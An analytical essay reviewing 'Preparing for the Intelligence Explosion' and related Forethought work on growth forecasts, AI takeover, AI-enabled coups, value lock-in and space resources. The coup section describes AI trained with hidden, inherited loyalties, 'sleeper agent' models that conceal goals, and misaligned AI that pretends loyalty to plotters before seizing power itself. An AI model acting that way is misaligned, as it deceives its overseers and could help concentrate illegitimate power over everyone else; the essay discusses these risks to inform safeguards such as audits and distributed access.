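# The grand challenges and AGI preparedness proposals in Forethought's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

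## The paper's forecast and why it says alignment is not enough

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, both of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world could handle very fast AI progress well. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid and sustained rise in the combined capabilities of AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade. Most of the paper is about what an intelligence explosion would bring, including new weapons, new ways to seize power, a scramble for resources in space, and AI systems that may deserve moral consideration.

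MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against what they call the "all or nothing" view, which is common among people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every cognitive field. On this view, the outcome depends entirely on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If alignment fails, misaligned systems permanently disempower humanity, which is called AI takeover, and no other problem matters. If it succeeds, people hand their remaining problems to an aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond with a forecast of how fast things would move, and then an argument about timing that depends on the forecast less than one might expect.

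### The forecast

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort, the research work of all AI systems measured in equivalent human researchers, grows 25-fold a year or more on early-2025 trends, because efficiency gains let the same chips do about 10 times as much each year and the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. They expect AI's total contribution to match that of human researchers within two decades, and think this is fairly likely within years. Total research effort would then grow at close to AI's rate.

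To turn effort into progress they borrow an "idea production function" from growth economics:

g = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S the number of researchers or their AI equivalents, A the current level of technology, and α a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, reflects researchers getting in each other's way, so doubling their number speeds up progress by only about 68%. The exponent β, set at 2.4, reflects easy ideas being found first, which makes further progress harder. With these values, 4% yearly growth in researchers sustains 1.25% yearly growth in technology, and a "century" of progress is the amount a hundred years at that rate would bring.

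Making progress ten times faster requires an immediate 21.5-fold increase in S, then 40% growth every year to hold the pace as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, S grows about 600-fold in total. If S grows steadily instead, it needs slightly more growth, roughly doubling every year for a 1,000-fold increase over the decade. Because some experiments are slow and equipment is scarce, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply this by another ten, to 10,000-fold.

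The paper's conservative scenario is well above this threshold. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI never enters a loop of improving its own software. Even so, after parity, AI research effort grows fivefold each year, or by a factor of about 10^7 over the decade. One passage of the paper gives ten billion for this scenario, but the table gives 10^7, which matches ten years of fivefold growth. Without the allowance for experiments, that much effort yields over three hundred years of progress.

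Human deliberation would not speed up to match. At ten times the pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only a day to decide, he and his colleagues would probably have chosen a far riskier course.

### Testing the forecast

Most of the dispute about bottlenecks concerns the extra factor of ten for experiments and equipment. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into thinking, with a weight of 0.7, and physical work and equipment, with a weight of 0.3, and they hold the physical part fixed. Their numbers then imply a required increase of about 7,400-fold, so 10,000 is a fair round figure. But the formula lets extra thinking make up for missing equipment without limit. It implies that a laboratory with one microscope and a billion analysts would keep getting faster as more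 analysts joined, which is hard to believe.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" responds that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly even while drug trials remain slow. That is true, but a century's worth of progress concentrated in mathematics would raise rather different problems from a century's worth of progress in weapons and robots.

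The most awkward result for the forecast appears in another footnote, which credits the economist Phil Trammell. In this model, AI researchers do the easily divided work first and gradually run out of it, so the pace of progress rises with the logarithm of their number. Multiplying research effort by 10^7 then raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is about thirteen times faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case "no longer seems clear", especially as the model leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. The case is even weaker than they admit, because growth reaches 19.6% only once the whole increase in effort has arrived. If effort grows fivefold a year, as in the conservative scenario, growth averages about 10.6% and the decade yields about seventy years' worth of progress. That would still be very fast, but it falls short of a century's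 worth, and including the omitted effect would lower the figure further.

Trammell (2026) has since turned the point into a general argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. Better tools raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, but building those tools is itself research. If the tools improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard forecast holds. If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion comes later. If they only just sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Few people have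 measured which of these cases holds. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he disputes the usual evidence for it and, above all, the predicted dates.

Arvind Narayanan disputes an earlier step in the argument. He is a computer scientist who, with Sayash Kapoor, argues for seeing AI as a "normal technology", and he was responding to a chart from the AI company Anthropic on how much of its research AI now carries out. Narayanan points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams ship moderately faster, but the benefit to users is unclear and the engineers are still needed. He expects the same of research: AI will take over the tasks people can specify, and humans will keep the essential work between them, which is hard to formalise. Another worry is that researchers who all use similar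 models will converge on similar ideas, so that each produces more while the field advances less.

Narayanan's objection disputes the forecast's starting point more than the forecast itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what happens once AI can do almost all the cognitive work of research, including the work between individual tasks. If Narayanan is right, that point is further away than a chart of automated tasks suggests. The software precedent is decent evidence about the present but rather weak evidence about future systems.

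The paper's faster scenario also needs a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI then improves it further, with no need for more chips. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse gave this loop roughly even odds of driving accelerating progress. The outcome depends on r, the ratio λ/β from the formula above, applied to AI software. Each round of improvement comes faster than the last if r is above 1, and the loop dies out if r is below 1. For the whole economy, the exponents in the 2025 paper give a ratio of about 0.31, which is why its forecast needs a huge increase in AI researchers and can't rely on general technological progress to speed itself up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the fullest review since the 2025 paper, reports central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research.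 At the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress runs ten times faster after about a year and a half, provided nothing else slows it.

That proviso covers several large uncertainties. The 90% intervals around the estimates are wide, with the widest running from 0.38 to 2.7, and two of the three include values below 1. The historical data come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from hardware. Experiments might also need ever more computing power as models grow, which could stop the loop entirely, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The group includes Tom Davidson of Forethought and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so their assessment is not fully independent, but they are candid about the gaps.

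How far a loop could run is a separate question. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, thought it about 60% likely that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Forethought reopened the question in October 2026 with a post called *Humans Are Not Chinchillas*. Chinchilla is a 2022 language model whose makers worked out how to balance a model's size against the amount of data it learns from. Applied to brains, the same balance implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, explains in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) why he doubts the estimate built on this. His doubt also applies to the 2025 paper, which uses the Chinchilla balance to suggest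 that human brains would learn best from about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime supplies, and so that AI could far outdo them. If Tillman is right, the paper loses one of its arguments for a high ceiling. This would have little effect on the conservative scenario, which doesn't include such a loop.

So if AI really can replace researchers, the claim that progress will be much faster than now is fairly well supported. The figure of a century of progress in a decade is less certain than it sounds in the paper's main text.

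### What counts as a grand challenge

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the developments that would arrive in quick succession grand challenges. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. The bottom of the scale is immediate, painless human extinction, and the top is a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and cooperates to bring about the best outcome. Expected value is calculated with the probabilities an idealised observer would hold at the time, given the evidence, and with the correct values or, if there are none, the values people would settle on after reflection.

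The philosopher Toby Ord's better-known term, existential risk, covers threats to "humanity's longterm potential". The term "grand challenge" is broader because it includes smaller losses, such as those from a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources. It also takes into account how likely good outcomes are, not just whether they remain possible. If a revolt could topple a world dictatorship but almost certainly won't, humanity's potential is technically intact, but most of the expected value is lost. The definition also works for someone who cares only about the next few decades, since a development can change the value of that period too.

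The paper's list has ten headings: AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, power-concentrating mechanisms, value lock-in mechanisms, AI agents and digital minds, space governance, new competitive pressures, epistemic disruption (which could damage or improve how people reason together), abundance, and unknown unknowns. The list includes abundance because failing to share or use enormous new wealth would also be a loss.

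A bar of 0.1% is low. If the future were otherwise worth the full scale, anything that changed the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would meet it. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't put a number on any of the ten problems, so readers can tell from the list that a problem matters, but not whether it matters as much as takeover or a thousandth as much.

### Leaving a challenge to later AI

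Someone who holds the all-or-nothing view could accept the entire list and still see no reason to start work. They would argue that most of these problems come with or after superintelligence, which will make them irrelevant if it is misaligned and handle them better than anyone could today if it is aligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is sometimes right. For example, they think nobody should spend heavily on searching for drug candidates by hand if AI is about to transform drug discovery, because AI would soon far exceed the early effort. They also expect that nanotechnology and tools for reshaping human preferences will probably arrive late, so they see limited value in preparing for them now, beyond having a few people who know the subject.

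Waiting for AI to help with a challenge fails, first, when the challenge arrives before the help does. AI may be able to disrupt public reasoning before it can help anyone govern the disruption. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a state, and that group would then control the superintelligence that came later. AI that is capable enough to cause a problem will sometimes be capable enough to help with it, but Chan and colleagues describe a case where equal capability on both sides isn't enough. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, shipped and injected into each person.

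Some problems need to be addressed long before they arise. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms may shape the drone armies of the 2030s. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, even with a superintelligence's help. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so whoever is in charge when the intelligence explosion starts may well be in charge throughout. Some agreements, such as a promise between rivals to share power afterwards, are possible only while nobody knows who will win.

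The last reason not to wait for AI's help is that early work can change when that help comes, what it is like and who gets it. A government that can't buy or safely use advanced AI will go without AI advice in the months when it most needs it, and removing the procurement obstacles could take longer than those months. A developer's model specification, its written statement of how its AI should behave, may determine whether a future AI adviser flatters a president or argues back. Access could be limited to a few company leaders or extend to nearly everyone. The paper's claim is hard to dispute here, because "aligned superintelligence will sort it out" is true only if the right people have it, ask it and listen.

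A slower explosion would weaken the case for hurrying with treaties more than the case against relying on later AI. If the explosion took thirty years instead of ten, a treaty that needs six years to negotiate would no longer be an emergency. But the time between AI good enough to cause a problem and AI good enough to solve it would probably grow, so challenges of the first kind would have longer to do damage.

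### The objection that takeover comes first

This does not persuade people who expect AI takeover almost regardless of what is done. Greg Colbourn, who wants a global moratorium on superintelligence, puts the chance of takeover at about 90% if it is built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for over two decades, also holds that takeover is the default outcome and that governments should halt development. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this view some support when they write that there are "reasonable arguments" for expecting takeover by default, without concerted efforts to prevent it. Nearly every other heading on the list is relevant only if humans are still in control, so on this view there is little point in planning for digital rights or asteroid claims.

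Moorhouse has replied to Colbourn that "default" means what happens if nobody takes countermeasures, not what will probably happen. Moorhouse also argues that even a large risk of losing everything doesn't mean all effort should go into that one risk. Suppose one person puts the chance of takeover at 1% and another puts it at 60%, and that work against takeover and other work are equally tractable and equally neglected. Work against takeover is then 60 times as important for the second person as for the first. Other work matters only if there is no takeover, which has a 99% chance for the first person and a 40% chance for the second, so it is about 0.4 times (40/99) as important for the second person, a reduction of only a little more than half.

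At Colbourn's 90%, the same calculation gives 10/99, so other work keeps about a tenth of the value it has for the optimist. That is a much bigger cut, and even so the comparison makes the reply look stronger than it is, because it compares two people's priorities. Colbourn, deciding what to work on, weighs 90 against 10, so if tractability and stakes are equal, takeover work is worth nine times as much as other work. The reply rebuts the claim that nothing else matters, but it does little to rebut the claim that takeover matters most, and Moorhouse largely grants this for anyone who finds takeover overwhelmingly likely.

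This argument depends heavily on the assumption about tractability. Colbourn suspects that aligning a superintelligence may be impossible in principle. If so, technical alignment research achieves nothing, however high the risk, and the only useful work against takeover is stopping anyone from building a superintelligence. Colbourn concludes that the calculation no longer applies, because a moratorium would leave no superintelligence to prepare for, and without a moratorium nobody would be left to benefit from the preparation.

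This partly supports Colbourn's position. If a moratorium is feasible and alignment isn't, campaigning for the moratorium should come first, and the assumption of equal tractability was wrong. But other work matters in proportion to the chance that takeover doesn't happen, so a successful moratorium would make that work more important. Colbourn accepts that the remaining challenges become relevant once the world can build superintelligence safely or decides to run the risk. A moratorium would postpone some of them, but others could arise while it was in force, since seizing a state or engineering a pathogen may need only AI well short of superintelligence. A body strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban would also immediately pose another challenge the paper lists, the concentration of power.

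## Seizures of power, new weapons and lasting regimes

Dictators have always needed soldiers to put down uprisings, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse an order, go on strike or change sides. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could end this dependence if machines that obey one person do the work of the army, the police and the civil service. The result could be a human takeover, in which a person or small group uses obedient AI to seize lasting control of a state or the world.

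### How a small group could seize a state

The most detailed account of how AI could help people seize power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that outperforms top human experts at the skills a coup requires, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computer systems. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that even established democracies are at risk.

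The means for a coup can exist before anyone plans one. Suppose tension with a rival power leads an army to replace soldiers with robots quickly. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey orders, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want armies to ensure that no one person commands enough machines to take over, for instance by requiring several senior officials to approve an order.

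The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who has replaced the company's staff with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later generations until secretly loyal systems were running weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Forethought recommends that auditors examine models, training data and training code for hidden goals, and that armies develop their systems with AI from several independent companies. Both measures would be weakest when one company is far ahead, because the auditors would have worse AI than the company they audit, and armies would have to accept worse systems to use several suppliers.

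A big lead would also give a few people sole use of the strongest AI. They might hack existing military robots, many of which could share flaws if the same AI designed them. Or they might build their own force in automated factories, with no human workers to notice and report it. They wouldn't need to match the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Forethought proposes that governments use powerful hacking AI to secure critical systems before anyone deploys it widely, and that they forbid private companies from developing advanced weapons without government oversight.

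AI could also help people seize power by older methods. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some elected leaders have dismantled the checks on their power one at a time. A leader could do this faster by using AI for legal analysis, propaganda and investigations, and could enforce neglected laws only against opponents. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, much as some governments with large resource revenues have become less accountable.

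A leader strong enough to stage a coup may also be strong enough to remove the safeguards against one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this, but point out that a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI supplier without the supplier's agreement, and that many people would seize power only if it were easy. These points seem right for an ambitious general or executive, but they are less reassuring about a popular president. In one of their scenarios, a president orders the use of loyal AI throughout the executive branch. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it, so training AI to follow the law would do little good.

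### Why alignment does not prevent it

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of people using AI to seize power to arrive earlier than the danger of AI takeover. A misaligned AI would have to start from nothing and defeat everyone, whereas a president or a general already has money, authority and troops, so could seize power with less capable AI.

AI may become able to take over by itself soon after it becomes able to help people stage a coup. Most of the coup scenarios need AI that surpasses the best human experts, and several also need it to be running armies and governments, by which point it might be able to seize power itself. In April 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar judged existing AI too limited to help much with a coup, but AI has advanced a long way since, so their judgement now offers little reassurance.

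Alignment does not rule out a coup, because the people an AI is aligned with may intend one. In that case, better alignment makes the AI more reliable in helping them. Developers could instead align AI with something broader, such as the law, so model specifications that tell it to refuse illegitimate orders matter. Misaligned AI could also help a coup. Forethought describes plotters who unknowingly rely on AI that only pretends to be loyal, succeed for a while, and then lose power to it. So even someone who worries only about AI takeover has a reason to prevent human coups.

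### Whether a head start keeps growing

A coup in one country threatens the rest of the world far more if that country can come to dominate it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example of how a small economic lead could become a huge one. Suppose a country's output at time t is e^(t²), so that growth itself keeps speeding up, and a rival is one unit of time further along the same path, with output e^((t+1)²). The ratio between them is

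e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader is about 2.7 times as large at t = 0, 20 times at t = 1 and 148 times at t = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, with output e^t, the same head start would keep the leader about 2.7 times as large forever. The follower is one unit of time behind in both cases, but in the first case the leader grows by a larger factor in each successive unit.

The example assumes that growth keeps accelerating, which Trammell's work on bottlenecks gives some reason to doubt. If automation raised growth to a faster, steady rate, a one-year lead would be worth more than it is now, but the ratio would stop rising. The example also leaves out trade, copying and war.

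Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts the first two back in. Once countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already have. America alone might pass half through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take America to about 70%. That comparison is generous to America. Eight times a quarter would be 200% of world output, so the calculation only works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output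 to everyone else's. Britain must also have started below 12.5%, and a small economy has far more room to multiply its share.

Copying is a bigger problem for the argument, because the leader has to discover each technology, while followers can copy it by, for example, buying a robot and taking it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by directing production abroad, and the new machines would end up there. To prevent this, the government would have to block sales that its own companies badly want to make. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep others from getting its technology. It thinks the most likely way this would happen is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI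 chips to leave authoritarian countries behind.

Members of such a bloc would worry about being excluded later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners can break away from the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later break away from the other 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the bloc together. A group that had already seized one government would have less trouble because it could order the blockade, so a national coup might turn into a global one.

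### A bargain before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse want rivals such as the United States and China to agree on how to divide power while either might still win, because a winner would have little reason to share. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of getting everything.

This is true only if each extra unit of resources matters less than the one before. To someone who values every unit equally, the two are worth the same. Suppose instead that the value of a share is its square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as everything. The guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, and the gamble 0.2.

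On this assumption, a side that puts its chance of winning at p will accept any share above p². If both rivals think they have a 60% chance, at least one is too optimistic, but each needs only 36%, which leaves 28% to negotiate over. If both think they have an 80% chance, each needs 64% and no deal is possible. When both sides are equally confident, a deal is possible only if each puts its chance below about 71%. Mutual overconfidence can therefore prevent a deal that would benefit both.

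How easily it does so depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) assumes a steeper decline, in which every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same amount. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser is left with one. At even odds, each side would give up the gamble for anything over 100 units, and an equal split offers 5,000. Forethought assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but an equal split could satisfy them even if both were overconfident. Two rivals who each believed they had an 80% chance of winning would need only about 1,600 units apiece, and both would still accept the split if each believed its chance was 92%. The hardest rulers to bargain with would be those for whom extra resources barely lose value, such as a zealot who wants the entire world run on the right principles.

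In the same model, waiting makes the bargain worse on average, because news that moves the odds closer to even adds less to the gain than an equally large shift away from even removes. Once each side has its minimum, 98% of the total is left over at even odds, 60% at odds of 90 to 10, and under 9% at 99 to 1.

Enforcement is the hardest part because no authority stands above the great powers, and sanctions hardly matter to a country that can win everything by cheating. One option is for both sides to grow at the same pace and inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their arms treaties, so that neither can gain a decisive advantage in a single move. They could also install AI that punishes their own side for cheating, or jointly build an AI-run armed force that follows only the treaty's terms. All of these options depend on each side seeing what the other is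 doing, but the decisive technology might be easy to develop in secret. A shorter-term agreement would be easier to sign, but both sides might start racing again as it came up for renewal.

Forethought concludes that deals between great powers are the most promising early agreements but also the hardest to achieve. It is "more hopeful than not" that they could be enforced, but that optimism rests mostly on untested technology, and failure would do the most harm in deals of this kind.

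### New weapons

A country that expects to lose the race and has no deal may prefer to fight while it still can. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to create this pressure repeatedly. Even defensive technology can make war more likely. If a nuclear power developed missile defences that let it attack without fearing retaliation, a rival that saw this coming might strike first. The Cold War superpowers limited their missile defences by treaty so that each side would stay vulnerable and be less tempted to attack.

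Progress would also make mass harm easier to cause. As engineering a dangerous pathogen takes less money and skill, more people become able to do it, including small groups that no threat of retaliation would deter. Attackers may gain faster than defenders in other areas too. It is already much cheaper to build a swarm of drones than to stop one, and automated industry could produce older weapons in far larger numbers. Between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, the destructive power of the world's explosives grew about ten-thousandfold. New weapons could also shift power towards reckless groups, because groups that care about human life can't credibly blackmail others by threatening to release a plague.

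MacAskill and Moorhouse propose speeding up technologies that protect people. Their examples, all concerning disease, include installing far-ultraviolet lamps indoors, stockpiling advanced protective equipment, and building systems to detect and track new pathogens. Unlike missile defence, none of these measures threatens a rival. They would also help against natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if the forecast of an intelligence explosion is wrong.

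The case for buying lamps and masks now to protect against disease is fairly strong. Even if automated factories will soon make them almost free, AI that helps to design a pathogen may come years before those factories do. The paper offers much less against drones or larger nuclear arsenals, which would have to be limited by the kind of agreements that are hard to enforce.

AI surveillance of a whole population is another possible defence, because it might catch someone preparing an attack or plotting a coup. But it would also help a government find every dissident, which would help a bad regime last.

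### Regimes that could last

Regimes have ended because rulers died, supporters lost faith, successors wanted something different, or foreigners invaded. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could remove each of these causes, which could lead to value lock-in, where particular values or a regime become fixed for a very long time. For example, a ruler could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing the state's AI workforce with fresh copies, so that its loyalty never fades.

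In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains how a dominant power could preserve a whole constitution. It would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, then build all police and military machines to obey that AI. It would store copies of the AI in many places in case of damage. Because an AI that keeps learning might drift from its original goals, the power would regularly reload the first version to check the later ones. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

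Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's machines obeyed it. This might prevent a war, but technology that could enforce a power-sharing bargain would also make mistakes in it much harder to undo, and both countries might be stuck with terms they had come to regret.

A world government, whether it arose by conquest or agreement, would face no pressure from foreign rivals. It could begin with only a modest hold on power. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

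Whether a regime can last this way depends on how often a stage fails. Ten stages of this kind add up to a little over 10,000 years. A regime with a 95% chance of surviving each stage has about a 60% chance of surviving all ten, and one with a 90% chance at each stage has about a 35% chance. To last indefinitely, a regime's chance of survival would have to rise with every stage. MacAskill thinks this could happen, because there will eventually be few new technologies left that could disrupt it.

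The economist Robin Hanson doubts most of this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Cities, firms and nations can live more or less indefinitely and still change their values, and software that nobody maintains decays. Immortality also doesn't help anyone take over the world, since it is easy to imagine many immortals competing. Lasting lock-in would require one power to take over and then keep its values fixed, and Hanson thinks the sudden leap in AI that would make this possible is unlikely.

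MacAskill answers part of this in a later essay. Reloading the original AI is a direct remedy for drifting values, and firms and nations have never had anything like it. But the original would have to rule on situations its makers never imagined, and those in power would have to keep choosing to consult it. He is also quite confident that a small lead could become decisive, which the problem of copying makes doubtful. He estimates, as a personal judgement rather than a calculation, that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could turn out to be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. On this evidence, a regime that lasts for centuries seems quite possible. The case for one that lasts forever is much weaker, though centuries of tyranny would be bad enough to justify some effort now.

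In the book, MacAskill wanted society to delay irreversible choices and limit competition between value systems until people had reflected properly. Hanson also objects that any central power strong enough to enforce this could impose its own values permanently, which is the outcome MacAskill wanted to prevent. The same objection applies to a jointly built treaty army, and it is a reason to prefer remedies that spread power out.

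### Spreading chips and access

The main proposals for these problems in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would spread power out. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain distributed across democratic countries, and they want many parties, within and across countries, to keep their access to frontier AI. That way, if one government fell to a coup, others would still have their own computing power and capable AI. Supply chains take years to move, so this work should start early.

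Distributing chips this way would do more to prevent domination by one country than by a group of countries. The United States and its allies already produce over half of world output, so a plan that strengthened all of them could help the bloc outgrow the rest of the world. Whether that is a danger or an advantage depends on how far one trusts the bloc to stay democratic. More data centres in more countries would also give thieves more places to steal a model from.

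Broad access also carries a risk, because AI that helps citizens resist a coup can help someone attack them. MacAskill and Moorhouse would withhold particular dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons, while sharing the rest widely. Similarly, Forethought would ideally give the public AI that is good at general intellectual work and strategy. If that proved too dangerous, it would still share such AI with many people inside the AI company, with the company's auditors and oversight bodies, and with both the executive and the legislature. A parliament could then get advice as good as the president's, even if the public did not have access.

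This compromise works reasonably well for biology, where most people can do without the dangerous knowledge. It works less well for computer security, because people have to find a flaw before they can either fix it or exploit it. Securing critical systems before a wide release is sensible, but until then a small group has sole use of a powerful hacking tool, which makes a coup easier. Forethought wants several people, with AI help, to closely monitor how that group uses the tool. This protects against misuse only to the extent that the monitors are independent of whoever runs the project.

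## Claims on space resources and the treatment of digital minds

Nobody owns the asteroids, and AI systems have no legal rights of their own. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect both facts to matter a great deal, though perhaps only late in an intelligence explosion. They still want work on both issues to start now, because the first rules in a new field tend to last. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and early decisions about asteroid mining or the legal standing of AI could be just as durable.

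In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill gives another reason to treat the two together: nobody yet knows what the right rules are. He therefore wants early rules to be explicitly temporary and to lapse unless lawmakers renew them. He points to Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, which began under interim agreements. Its members started to renegotiate after five years, and the final agreements took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

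This advice contains some tension. If early rules tend to last, a "temporary" rule may remain in place long after it stops making sense, and if they don't, there is less reason to hurry.

### How a lead becomes a claim

A country or company with the best AI and robots could start by claiming resources on Earth. It could sign exclusive deals for rare minerals, buy the best sites for power stations before anyone else saw their value, and file patents on a huge scale. It could then build solar farms across the high seas, which no state owns. Its legal right to do so would be unclear, but rivals would have to remove the farms to undo the claim.

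Space offers far more energy than Earth, which intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output (the paper's figure of "two-billionths" is more than four times too high). Industry on Earth also has a limit, because machines generating half as much power as the planet receives in sunlight would warm it by tens of degrees. Capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output in space, and turning a tenth of that into useful work, would supply more than a billion times as much energy as humanity uses today. Whoever did this first could come to dominate everyone else without attacking them or even making them poorer.

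MacAskill and Moorhouse compare claiming space resources to the expansion of Russia, which grew its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and remains powerful largely because of that land. The example shows that territorial gains can last through revolutions. But Russia took much of the land by force, so its expansion is poor evidence that a peaceful grab would work.

Forethought's later research makes the peaceful version look even weaker. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) consider a leader that fills the best orbits with data centres and claims the best sites on the Moon. They estimate that this would add $49–73 billion to the cost of about $1 trillion that a rival would face to build a comparable presence. That is an increase of 5–7%, which a rival able to spend $1 trillion could probably afford.

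Shutting rivals out of space would take force, most plausibly interceptors in orbit that destroy rockets as they launch. Stone and colleagues estimate that such a system would cost $150–390 billion to set up. Rivals could respond by launching many rockets at once, attacking the interceptors or threatening war on Earth. Stone and colleagues think it about 85% likely that growth in space gives the first mover a big lead that rivals could still overcome, and only about 5% likely that the first mover gains complete dominance by shutting rivals out. These are personal judgements that leave aside other ways of winning through space.

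The forceful version has become less hypothetical. *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (Salter, 2026) reports that the US Air Force secretary said in September 2026 that America has weapons in orbit. However, a weapon that can disable a satellite can't necessarily stop a rocket. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) suggests that America may also soon have around 99% of the world's launch capacity, once Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, is in service. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to lock others out but to refrain from using them.

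### Settling other stars

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that settling other stars would be surprisingly cheap for a civilisation that already had industry in space. The energy needed to bring a mass m up to speed v is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Ten billion probes would be roughly enough to send one to every galaxy within reach. If each had a mass of one kilogram, accelerating them all to 99% of the speed of light (γ ≈ 7.1) would take about 5.5 × 10^27 joules, which the Sun emits in about 14 seconds.

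This figure ignores losses and braking. Even a perfect rocket, which turned all its fuel into light, would have to set out with about 14 kilograms for every kilogram that came to rest at the other end. That raises the energy needed to a little over three minutes of the Sun's output, not counting the energy used to make the fuel. The larger problem is that nobody can collect the Sun's whole output. It would take about a thousand years for all the sunlight reaching Earth to add up to the original 14 seconds' worth.

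The probe's one-kilogram mass is also a guess. Data storage would take up little of it, since two grams of storage as dense as DNA could hold maps of the connections in a million human brains. The probe would also need machinery that could build an industry from whatever it found on arrival. An acorn weighing a few grams can grow into an oak, but it has soil, air and water, and nobody has built a machine of any size that can do the equivalent on bare rock.

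If the first to reach a star system could also defend it, the initial division of the stars might be permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think defenders would have the advantage, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances for little gain and a defender could surround its star system with dust. At 99% of light speed, a collision with a one-milligram grain releases as much energy as about 130 tonnes of TNT. This defensive advantage is a reasonable guess, but little more, since an attacker could slow down before reaching the dust, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say they know of no standard work on the question. The argument also applies poorly to attackers who want to destroy a system rather than own it.

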